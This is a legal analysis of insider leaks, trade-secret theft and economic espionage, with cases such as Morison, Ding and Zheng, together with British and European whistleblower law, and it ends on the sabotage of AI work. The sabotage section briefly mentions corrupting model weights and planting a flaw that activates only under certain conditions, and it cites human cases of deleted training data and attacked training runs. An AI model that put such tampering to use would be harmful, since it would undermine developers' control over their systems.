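In *United States v. Rosen* (2006), a case against two pro-Israel lobbyists, Judge T.S. Ellis tried to protect well-meaning speakers. He held that in cases about information, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended in bad faith to harm the United States or help a foreign government. The government dropped the case in 2009. In 2012, Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to follow Ellis in the case of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer charged with giving secrets to journalists.

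### Why a good motive doesn't lead to an acquittal

Samuel Morison's case was a poor test of leakers' rights because he hoped to get a job from his leak. He analysed Soviet ships for the US Navy and did paid work on the side for *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a British naval publication. In 1984 he took three secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier from a colleague's desk, cut off the markings and posted them to the editor of *Jane's Defence Weekly*, where he wanted to work. He argued that Congress had meant the Espionage Act to apply only to spies. The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld his conviction, for which he had received a two-year sentence, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988).

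In *United States v. Morison* (U.S. Court of Appeals, 1988), Judge Donald Russell relied mainly on the text of the statute. Section 793 applies to "whoever" and makes no exception for the press. Because section 794 already covers foreign agents, he reasoned that section 793 must cover other people. Morison pointed out that the government had only once before prosecuted a leaker under these provisions alone. Russell replied that such cases are hard to prove and that a trial may reveal more secrets. He also saw no First Amendment right for an intelligence employee to steal secret documents, even if a newspaper wants them. Judge Wilkinson agreed with the result but addressed the warning from The Washington Post and other news organisations that the case could change how officials deal with reporters.

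The ruling doesn't depend on Morison's selfishness, so it also covers people with better motives. A public-interest defence would allow an accused leaker to be acquitted if the leak did the public more good than harm. Congress never wrote one into the Act, and judges have been unwilling to add one, partly because they think the executive is better placed to decide what must stay secret. They usually treat evidence of motive as irrelevant because motive is not an element of the crime. Daniel Ellsberg later recalled that when his lawyer asked him at his 1973 trial why he had copied the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, the judge stopped him from answering. In 2013 a military judge excluded most evidence of motive from the trial of Chelsea Manning, an army analyst who had given hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks.

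Motive can still affect the sentence, though the recent cases show no simple pattern.

| Person | What they disclosed | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ellsberg | The Pentagon Papers | The New York Times and other newspapers | Judge dismissed the case, 1973 |
| Reality Winner | One report on Russian hacking of American election systems | The Intercept | 63 months, 2018 |
| Daniel Hale | At least 17 documents, many on drone strikes | A reporter | 45 months, 2021 |
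| Jack Teixeira | Hundreds of pages, including material on the war in Ukraine | An online chat group | 15 years, 2024 |

Winner, Hale and Teixeira all pleaded guilty under section 793(e), Winner and Hale to one count each and Teixeira to six. Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, mostly wanted to impress his friends. His sentence suggests that judges punish large and purposeless disclosures more severely, but Winner received a longer sentence for leaking one report than Hale did for leaking at least 17.

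Hale's case is the closest to the engineer's. He had helped find targets for drone strikes in Afghanistan, and a document he leaked indicated that nearly nine out of ten people killed in one five-month period were not the intended targets. At sentencing, the judge told him he could have spoken out against the drone programme without taking documents.

The judge dismissed the charges against Daniel Ellsberg because of the government's misconduct, which included an illegal wiretap and a break-in at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist by men working for the White House. No jury ever decided whether the Espionage Act covered what he had done. His case therefore doesn't prove that a leaker with a good cause can win, although people sometimes cite it that way.

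### The argument over strictness

The government argues for strictness partly because foreign intelligence services read the news and may learn as much from a leak as from a spy. Morison's trial judge, Joseph Young, agreed that the danger is "just as great when this information is leaked to the press" (quoted in *Corporate Secrecy v. The Right*, Multinational Monitor, 1986). A leaker also sees only part of a programme, so she may misjudge how much a seemingly unimportant page reveals, and she can't undo the disclosure if she is wrong.

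Prosecutors also worry about trials, because a jury could not weigh a secret programme's harms and benefits without hearing about it, and almost any defendant can claim a noble motive afterwards. When an officer questioning Morison suggested that he might have wanted to help the Navy get more money, Morison eagerly agreed, although his letters to *Jane's* were about payment and a job.

Critics answer that the government tolerates leaks it finds useful. The Los Angeles Times' *Leaks Are Not Espionage* called Morison's conduct only slightly cruder than what Washington officials do every day to promote a project or damage a rival. Senior officials also seem to receive lighter punishment. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, gave notebooks full of highly classified material to his biographer and lover. In 2015 he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation and a fine. Critics also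 argue that agencies classify far too much, and that the people who handle internal complaints may report to those who approved the programme.

Federal judges already have procedures for using summaries in place of classified evidence, which weakens the worry about revealing secrets at trial. The argument that a leaker can't foresee the harm is stronger, but it depends on what she leaks. It is persuasive against publishing a table of a targeting system's blind spots, but much less so against publishing a clause that says whether a human must approve each strike.

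### Britain

British law punishes leakers less severely, with a maximum sentence of two years, but it doesn't offer a public-interest defence either. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers "government contractors", including employees of companies that supply the armed forces. For defence information, prosecutors must prove that the disclosure caused or was likely to cause damage, such as weakening the forces or endangering lives. The accused has a defence if she had no reasonable cause to expect such damage. Members of the intelligence services can commit an offence even if the disclosure does no damage.

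David Shayler, a former officer of Britain's security service, MI5, gave documents to a newspaper in 1997 and argued that he had acted in the public interest. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in *R v Shayler* (2002) that the Official Secrets Act 1989 contained no public interest defence. It found this compatible with freedom of expression because Shayler had other options. He could have complained to certain officials, or asked for permission to publish and then asked a court to review a refusal. A judge later sentenced him to six months in prison.

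Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, fared better. Before the invasion of Iraq, she leaked an American request for help in spying on members of the UN Security Council. She planned to argue that she had acted from necessity, to prevent an illegal war, and her lawyers asked to see the government's legal advice on the invasion. In February 2004 the prosecution offered no evidence and the case ended. Prosecutors said only that they no longer had a realistic prospect of conviction, so the case doesn't show that her defence would have worked.

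In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended that Parliament create a public-interest defence, but the National Security Act 2023 didn't include one.

### Six criteria from Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights weighs a leak's benefit against its harm. It applies Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression and binds 46 countries, including Britain. Its approach comes from *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja ran the press office of Moldova's chief prosecutor and gave a newspaper two letters, one of which showed a senior politician pressing prosecutors over a case against police officers. He lost his job, and the court ruled that Moldova had violated his rights.

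The court considers whether the person had another effective channel and acted in good faith, whether the information was authentic, how strong the public interest in it was, what harm the disclosure did and how severe the punishment was. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), it applied these criteria to an employee of the accounting firm PwC who had given a journalist clients' tax documents. Although the tax arrangements were legal, the court found sufficient public interest in the documents, because information can deserve protection if it feeds an important public debate. It held that even a fine of 1,000 euros was too severe.

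These rules also apply to secret services. In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the court ruled for an intelligence officer who had used a press conference to reveal apparently illegal phone tapping. However, states get more latitude on national security, and neither *Guja* nor *Halet* involved military secrets.

The non-binding Tshwane Principles, which civil society groups and academic centres published in 2013 after consulting more than 500 experts, would go further. They would give public employees and contractors a defence if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in secrecy. Under them, courts would consider whether the person revealed more than necessary, how great the risk of harm was and whether she tried internal procedures first. Even a leak that fails this test should not lead to criminal penalties unless it creates a real and identifiable risk of significant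 harm. That is harder for prosecutors to prove than the "potentially damaging" test a jury applied to Morison.

### One contract page in two courts

Suppose the engineer works in her employer's Paris office, on a contract with a European army. One unclassified page allows the model to send targets to a weapon without a person approving each one. The company's website says its contracts rule this out. She gives the page to a newspaper and the company fires her. French judges would decide first, but if she lost, Strasbourg would consider these points:

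1. Did she have another effective channel? She should normally have complained inside the company or to an authority before going public. If she told the legal department and heard nothing for three months, this favours her. If the executive who would handle her complaint had signed the contract, she might reasonably have skipped that step.
2. Is the page authentic? Like the disputed OpenAI paper, it could be a draft that the customer rejected. She needs to have checked, as far as she could, that the clause is in force. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), a doctor who reported suspected euthanasia without checking the patients' full files lost his case.
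3. Did she act in good faith? It helps that she took no money and had no grudge. Morison's hope of a job would have counted against him here.
4. Does the public have an interest in it? The interest is strong, because the page concerns who decides to kill and contradicts what the company told the public. After *Halet*, the clause doesn't have to be illegal.
5. How much harm did she cause? The company may lose customers, but a false assurance weakens its claim to sympathy. She should have removed prices and names. If the page had also described how the weapon recognises its targets, the danger to soldiers could outweigh everything in her favour.
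6. How severe was the punishment? Dismissal is severe, and a prison sentence would be harder still to justify.

She would probably win if she had complained internally before going public and had verified the page. A win at the European Court of Human Rights brings a judgment against the state and perhaps some compensation, often years later. Guja got his job back after winning his case but lost it again within days, and the court ruled for him a second time in 2018.

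If she worked in the United States and the Pentagon were the customer, her employer could fire her for the same disclosure and sue her for breach of contract. A judge might refuse to enforce the contract on public policy grounds, especially since she took only one page, but she couldn't count on that. Prosecuting her under the Espionage Act would be difficult if the government had never restricted access to the page.

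If the page is classified, the case becomes much easier to prosecute. She had lawful access, the clause concerns how the armed forces use a weapon, she knew the rules and the reporter had no clearance. Her complaint to the legal department, her care in removing names and the false statement on the website could all persuade a judge to give her a shorter sentence, but the jury deciding her guilt would probably hear little about them.

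## Who benefits: proving intent to help a foreign state or a rival

An insider may take files to benefit a foreign government or a competitor rather than to inform the public. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 covers theft for either beneficiary. It applies to trade secrets, so prosecutors can use it even if the government has never classified the files or restricted access to them. The Act contains two crimes that both involve taking a trade secret without permission but differ mainly in whom the person meant to benefit.

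### Two crimes in one Act

The table follows the statute as quoted in *United States v. Zheng* (Second Circuit, 2024). The fines come from Reuters.

| | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Knowingly stealing, copying, sending, receiving or possessing a trade secret without permission | The same |
| Who benefits | A foreign government, or its instrumentality or agent | Anyone except the owner |
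| Kind of benefit | Any kind, including strategic or reputational | Economic |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intends it, or knows it will follow | Intends it |
| Harm to the owner | Prosecutors need not prove it | The person intends or knows that the owner will suffer |
| Link to commerce | None | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Maximum for each count | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and $250,000 |

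A "foreign instrumentality" is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A state-owned chipmaker qualifies, but a private company in the same country does so only if the government's hold over it is strong enough.

A person can commit economic espionage under section 1831 without committing trade secret theft under section 1832, so the first crime isn't simply a worse form of the second. Suppose an engineer gives model weights to a foreign defence ministry for nothing, hoping to prevent a war. She knows that the ministry will gain a military advantage, which is enough for section 1831 whatever her motive. Section 1832 fits less well, since she may not have intended anyone to benefit economically.

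Section 1831 requires a person to know or intend that a foreign state "will" benefit, which is a stricter standard than the Espionage Act's "could be used". An employee who sells secrets to a private startup, vaguely aware that a government might one day get them, has probably committed only theft.

### A volunteer can commit economic espionage

Xiaoqing Zheng designed turbine seals for General Electric in New York State. He also ran two companies in China that were developing similar seals. In 2017 and 2018 he secretly sent GE design files to his own email account, and he passed some to his nephew and business partner in China.

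Zheng argued that section 1831 applies only if a foreign government sponsored or coordinated the theft. The Second Circuit disagreed because the statute mentions the foreign government only as the recipient of the benefit. "A volunteer spy is just as guilty as one recruited", the judges wrote. Zheng also said he had meant at most to make money for himself, but the court held that a person can intend to benefit both himself and a state.

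The evidence of that second intention was quite specific. Zheng had asked local governments in China for funding, kept officials informed of his progress, and negotiated agreements with state universities. His companies' papers explained how their products would serve national economic plans.

The court was less convincing when it added that the jury could treat Zheng's own companies as instrumentalities of the Chinese government. It relied partly on an expert who testified that the line between public and private bodies in China is "very blurred". If that testimony were enough, a jury could treat almost any large Chinese technology company as a government instrumentality. In Zheng's case, there was at least evidence that the government had supported his companies.

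The jury convicted Zheng on only one of 12 counts, conspiracy to commit economic espionage. It acquitted him on four and could not agree on the other seven. Conspiracy is easier to prove in one respect. Because the crime is the agreement, prosecutors had to show that Zheng believed the files were trade secrets, but not that they actually were. He received 24 months in prison, although the sentencing guidelines recommended at least 63.

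### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding was the first person convicted by a jury of economic espionage over AI. Google hired him in 2019 as a software engineer for its supercomputing data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account. The secrets concerned Google's specialised chips, networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train a large model, but did not include any model's weights.

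Sources give different counts of the material. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports more than 2,000 pages, while Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* cites more than 1,000, a figure from the 2025 indictment. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets. The larger figures probably cover everything Ding uploaded, and the smaller ones only part of it.

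His lawyers argued that the documents weren't secret, since more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. They also said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell anything. On January 29, 2026, after deliberating for three hours, the jury convicted him of seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each for every category of secret.

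### When the intent has to exist

Judge Vince Chhabria had refused to dismiss the espionage charges before the trial. Courthouse News quotes his ruling that section 1831 contains "no requirement" that a foreign government sponsor the theft. The Second Circuit reads the section the same way. Ding therefore couldn't win by showing that the Chinese government hadn't sponsored the theft. His better argument was about the order of events.

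| Date | What Ding did |
|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Uploaded Google's files to his personal account |
| About June 2022 | Discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup |
| Early 2023 | Was founding his own AI company in China, Zhisuan |
| September to December 2023 | Sought business with state-controlled bodies and applied for a government "talent plan" in Shanghai |
| December 2023 | Downloaded the files to his own computer, then resigned |

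The best evidence that he wanted to help China comes from the last months of 2023, when he promised in his talent-plan application to "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" of an international standard. But prosecutors had presented the uploads as the theft, and the uploads ended in April. The statute punishes a person who takes a secret "intending or knowing" that the offence will benefit a foreign government, and someone who first thinks of a government customer in September did not have that intention when he stole in April.

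At a hearing in June, prosecutors answered that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022. Chhabria called that inference a "real stretch". Prosecutors also said that the December download was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria asked how a theft that was complete in April could still be happening in December, and pointed out that prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft.

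He upheld the rest of the case on June 29 and left the question of intent for later, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On August 20 he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. In the order, as quoted by Mint, he found the evidence insufficient to show that Ding "knew or intended during the May 2022–April 2023 timeframe" that he would benefit the Chinese government.

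Chhabria gave a further reason that is harder to reconcile with *Zheng*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". But a company that sells a government a supercomputer normally benefits the government too, and the Second Circuit had held that private profit and benefit to a state can go together. The Second Circuit's decisions don't bind judges in California, and the timing alone was enough to decide Ding's case.

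Timing also explains much of the difference between the two results. Zheng was asking Chinese officials for money in 2016, before the earliest theft in the evidence, and he sent some of the files to China. Ding's dealings with state bodies mostly came after the uploads, and prosecutors did not show that he gave the files to anyone. Both men tried to conceal what they were doing, which suggests they knew it was wrong but doesn't show whom they meant to benefit.

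Prosecutors might have avoided the problem by clearly asking the jury to consider what Ding intended in autumn 2023, when he still possessed the files. Section 1831 also covers possessing a secret that one knows to be stolen, and the caption of the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* cites that part of the statute. The act and the intention would then have dated from the same months. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, add that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken proof of intent. Chhabria called the conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

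The ruling doesn't leave a large gap in the law. A person who steals a secret first and looks for a foreign buyer later can still go to prison for theft. If she then sends the secret to a state body, the delivery can be a separate act of economic espionage.

### The sentence, two appeals and sanctions

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding also had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. NDTV Profit reports that the standard range was zero to six months, but Chhabria thought it did not reflect how serious the theft was.

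Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions restored, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is challenging his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors usually can't appeal an acquittal, because nobody can be tried twice for the same offence. They can appeal this one because the jury had already convicted him, so a higher court could restore its verdict without a new trial.

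The government has meanwhile acted outside the courts, without having to convince a jury. On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the startup programme MiraclePlus and on three companies linked to it, under a 2023 law that covers firms that knowingly engage in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan its first funding in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and says it had no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI has nothing to do with stolen secrets.

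### Theft proved, espionage not

The case against Hanjuan Jin looked stronger than the case against Ding in several ways, but the espionage charges still failed. Jin was a software engineer at the telecommunications company Motorola. In 2006, while on medical leave, she sought a job with Sun Kaisens, a Chinese company that developed products for the Chinese military, and did some work for it. She returned to Motorola in February 2007, downloaded thousands of documents within days, and tried to board a flight to China on a one-way ticket. She was also carrying Chinese documents about military communications systems.

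Judge Ruben Castillo tried *United States v. Hanjuan Jin* (District Court, N.D. Illinois, 2012) without a jury. Prosecutors had chosen three Motorola documents and charged Jin with both theft and economic espionage for each. Castillo convicted her on all three theft counts but acquitted her on the espionage counts. He concluded that she had betrayed Motorola, but that there was not enough evidence that she had committed espionage for China.

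Prosecutors charged Jin with possessing the documents at the airport, months after she had begun dealing with Sun Kaisens, so timing wasn't the difficulty. They failed to prove that she intended or knew that her conduct would benefit the Chinese government. An employee can know that her next employer supplies an army without knowing that the three documents in her bag will be useful to that army.

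Castillo later sentenced her to four years for the thefts. Zheng received only two years for conspiring to commit the more serious crime, so the offence alone doesn't reliably predict the sentence.

Foreign companies that stand to benefit can be much harder to punish than insiders. In July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped its charges against Pangang Group, a state-owned Chinese company, and three subsidiaries, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). The department had accused them of conspiring to obtain DuPont's method of making a white pigment. Walter Liew, the American consultant who sold them the technology, had received a 15-year sentence in 2014.

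### Why foreign ties are weak evidence

Evidence of intent is often circumstantial, so investigators look at a suspect's nationality, family, travel and contacts. This can go badly wrong, as it did in the case of Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee. The FBI suspected him of spying for China and watched him for nearly two years without finding espionage. Prosecutors instead charged him with fraud and false statements, saying he had hidden his part-time work at a Beijing university from NASA, which is barred from funding joint projects with China.

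At the trial in June 2021, an FBI agent admitted giving Hu's university false information about him. The jury could not agree on a verdict. That September a judge acquitted Hu on all charges, in an order quoted in LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021). The judge found no proof that Hu intended to deceive NASA, which had received the research it paid for. By then Hu had spent more than a year under house arrest and lost his job, though the university later took him back.

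Hu's case did not involve trade secrets, so it does not bear directly on section 1831. But investigators could easily make the same mistake again, because many people who work on frontier AI come from abroad and have relatives, former classmates and job offers there. Chhabria seems to have worried about this in Ding's case. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case had it involved a different country.

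A foreign contact is stronger evidence of intent if something connects it to a particular file, such as a request for the file, a payment, a delivery or a message about what the recipient could do with it. The date of that connection also matters, as Ding's case shows. Zheng's applications for government money were good evidence of intent because they concerned the same technology as the files he took, but his birth in China was not evidence of it.

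### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The pending case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who worked at OpenAI, involves many foreign ties but no espionage charge. OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, and the FBI arrested him on October 9, 2026. He has pleaded not guilty. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the charge as using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reports a maximum sentence of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. To convict him, prosecutors don't need to prove that the recordings contained trade secrets or that he meant them for anyone else.

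Prosecutors nevertheless claim that the former OpenAI engineer was exchanging messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. He allegedly agreed, but wanted to wait until he had earned his OpenAI shares. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh dated three days after his arrest. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports a November 23 filing in which prosecutors said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations, many of them about possible trade secrets, and a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership.

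Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government and let investigators see his phone. The defence has also offered ordinary explanations for some of the evidence. He was about to start parental leave, and his wife had to leave the country under immigration rules, according to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. His lawyers said electronic devices found at his home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his bond. Consulates often help citizens in trouble, though a prosecutor may find the offer suspicious. OpenAI says it has seen no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

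Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused the engineer bail in October but granted it on November 24, on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes Tse's remark that, for the moment, there was "no spy story" before the court. The week before, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence that the engineer was a spy or a foreign agent, or that he had stolen trade secrets. But at the hearing, one of them said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The two statements may be consistent, since having such material doesn't by itself prove theft and the investigation was continuing. Prosecutors have since asked a judge to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).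 His trial is set for January 20, 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

To add a charge of economic espionage, prosecutors would have to prove that Alfozan obtained trade secrets and that he intended or knew that the Saudi state would benefit. Timing would be less of a problem than it was with Ding, because the alleged messages began before the alleged recordings. But an invitation to take a job isn't a request for secrets, and a person who expects to change employers may want to know his old employer's plans for selfish reasons. In November Chhabria, who also has a role in this case, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in jail unless the government disclosed evidence of a more serious crime.

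### Acting on a foreign government's orders

Another American offence depends on a person's relationship with a foreign government and doesn't require secrets to be involved. Under section 951 of Title 18, a person may not act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. An agent is someone who agrees to operate under that government's direction or control. The law exempts diplomats and most lawful business. The maximum sentence is ten years.

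Prosecutors used this law against Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships at Twitter. They accused him and a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, of looking up private information about users who criticised the Saudi government and passing it on. Alzabarah allegedly accessed the data of 6,000 users. Prosecutors said Saudi Arabia paid Abouammo $300,000 and gave him a luxury watch, according to Courthouse News' *Judge May Free Ex-Twitter Worker in Saudi Spying Case*. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and he received three and a half years in prison. Alzabarah had fled to Saudi Arabia. A dissident's telephone number is hardly a trade secret in the usual sense, but revealing it could do far more harm than a commercial loss.

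A volunteer like Zheng can commit economic espionage without being anyone's agent. An AI company employee who follows a foreign official's orders can violate section 951 even if she only reports which colleagues attend a protest.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act is a separate law, mainly about political influence. With some exceptions, it requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign governments, companies and other foreign "principals" to register with the Justice Department. Deliberate violations carry up to five years in prison. An engineer who campaigns against military AI because she believes in the cause doesn't have to register, but she might if a foreign embassy asked her to run the campaign.

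### Britain's foreign power condition

Britain's National Security Act 2023 uses one test, the "foreign power condition", for several offences. There are two ways to meet it:

1. The person acts for or on behalf of a foreign power, and knows this or reasonably ought to know it. This includes acting at the power's instigation, under its direction or control, with its financial or other assistance, or in collaboration with it. The act may also be part of a longer course of conduct that meets this description.
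2. The person intends the act to benefit a foreign power. Prosecutors don't have to identify which one.

A "foreign power" includes a foreign government, its agencies and a governing political party. Taking or disclosing a trade secret without authority carries up to 14 years in prison if the foreign power condition is met. The maximum is life imprisonment if the material is protected information, such as a secret defence file. In that case, prosecutors must also prove that the person acted for a purpose she knew, or should have known, was prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom.

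The first route is wider than section 1831 in one way, because an employee can be guilty if she failed to realise what should have been obvious. Suppose a consultancy with no visible clients pays a researcher in London £20,000 for her employer's training plans and asks her to deliver them to an embassy official. She can't defend herself by saying she never asked who the client was. An American prosecutor would have to persuade the jury that she actually knew, or deliberately avoided finding out.

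The second route is narrower than the American law because it requires intention. A jury may treat knowledge that a foreign power will benefit as evidence of intention, but knowledge alone isn't enough. A researcher who gives her employer's secrets to a newspaper, and regrets that foreign governments will read them too, probably doesn't meet the condition. She can still face other charges and a civil suit.

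The wording on a longer course of conduct might have helped prosecutors in a case like Ding's by letting them look beyond the months of the uploads. But they would still have had to prove that a foreign power directed, assisted or collaborated in the conduct, or that the defendant intended to benefit one, and an application to a talent plan doesn't count as assistance until someone grants it.

### Taking secrets to a rival company

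When an employee takes files to a competitor with no foreign government involved, the usual result is a civil suit. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the company must show that the employee acquired, disclosed or used a trade secret and knew, or had reason to know, that this was improper. It doesn't have to prove that she meant to benefit anyone. An engineer who copies her project folder "just in case" on her last day could therefore lose such a suit, even if no prosecutor could prove the intent that section 1832 requires.

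The new employer is harder to hold liable. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI's staff to obtain secrets about the Grok models and xAI's data centres. The complaint accused some departing employees of copying source code or other confidential material. OpenAI denied wanting anyone's secrets. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to revise it. The complaint contained a good deal about the employees' actions but too little about OpenAI's. Hiring people who have taken files doesn't prove that a company asked for the files or used them.

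This distinction is especially important in California, which refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. A researcher there can leave one AI developer, join another immediately, and take her general skill and experience with her. The federal Act also bars courts from keeping her out of a job merely because of what she knows. She still can't legally write out her old employer's secret training recipe from memory, but it is much easier to prove that she copied files than that she used what she remembered, so these disputes tend to concern downloads.

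Criminal cases over theft between American rivals are unusual, but they can lead to prison sentences. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving in 2016 to start a company that Uber soon bought. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber, which settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, longer than Ding's sentence even though no foreign government was involved. President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

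The outcome is less clear for someone who helps a rival for safety reasons. Suppose an engineer discovers that a competitor's model readily gives instructions for making nerve agents, and she sends the competitor her employer's secret method for preventing this. She takes no money and doesn't want a job there. Her employer could fire and sue her. To convict her under section 1832, prosecutors would have to prove that she intended the competitor to benefit economically. They could point out that she saved it months of research, and she could answer that she only wanted to stop its model from giving those instructions. That answer would be much weaker if a foreign government owned the competitor, because section 1831 covers every kind of benefit and it is enough that she knew the company would gain.

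## Tampering with AI work: the law of sabotage

An insider can also do serious damage without disclosing anything. She might delete a training dataset, corrupt a model's weights or add a flaw that appears only in certain conditions. American prosecutors would usually charge such sabotage as computer crime or property damage, because the federal sabotage statutes require a link to national defence. That link is hard to prove for most commercial work but much easier to prove for a military targeting model.

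### Computer damage

Section 1030 of Title 18, the main federal computer-crime law, makes it a crime to intentionally cause damage without authorisation by sending a program, code or command to a computer. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The definition covers deleting a dataset, which makes it unavailable, and secretly altering weights, which impairs their integrity. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison if the losses reach $5,000 within a year, or if the damage affects a computer that serves the government in national defence. It is higher if someone is hurt or killed.

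Employees sometimes argue that their job authorised them to delete files. *Van Buren* protects staff who misuse files they are allowed to open, but it doesn't help much here, because this offence depends on permission to cause the damage rather than permission to use the computer. Michael Thomas managed the computer systems of a Texas software company. Upset that it had fired a colleague, he deleted more than 600 files, disabled the backups and resigned. He pointed out that deleting files was part of his job, but the Fifth Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States v. Thomas* (2017) because nobody had authorised him to harm the company.

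A separate law, section 1361, makes it a crime to wilfully damage government property, including property a company is still making for the government. The maximum sentence is also ten years if the damage exceeds $1,000.

### Two Chinese cases about computing resources

Two of the best-documented cases of damage to AI work come from China, and neither reported motive was political. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes what prosecutors call Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. An engineer named Wang worked on AI-generated short dramas for a technology company. In summer 2024 the company told his department three times that it would lose access to its old servers and should move its data to new ones. On September 3, Wang logged in to the old servers anyway and deleted files belonging to the department that made AI games. When maintenance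 staff noticed 17 hours later, 89 terabytes were gone, including years of training material and several models the company had built, and the department's research stopped.

Wang said he had thought nobody needed the data. Prosecutors found that he had promised another engineer, Gao, secret use of the company's computing power and wanted to free storage for Gao's model. More than a month later, he told Gao he would dare to do it again. On March 4, 2026, a court sentenced him to five years and ten months for damaging a computer information system and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan, about $30,000. He appealed and lost. *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, also gives his purpose as freeing server space for personal use.

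ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, took a similar dispute to civil court. According to UDN's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, the company told staff that an intern had written and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack the training of his team's research project, because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. ByteDance dismissed the intern, a doctoral student named Tian Keyu, that August. Xu (2024) reported in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* that the company was demanding 8 million yuan for its losses, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. Tian had denied everything and blamed another intern.

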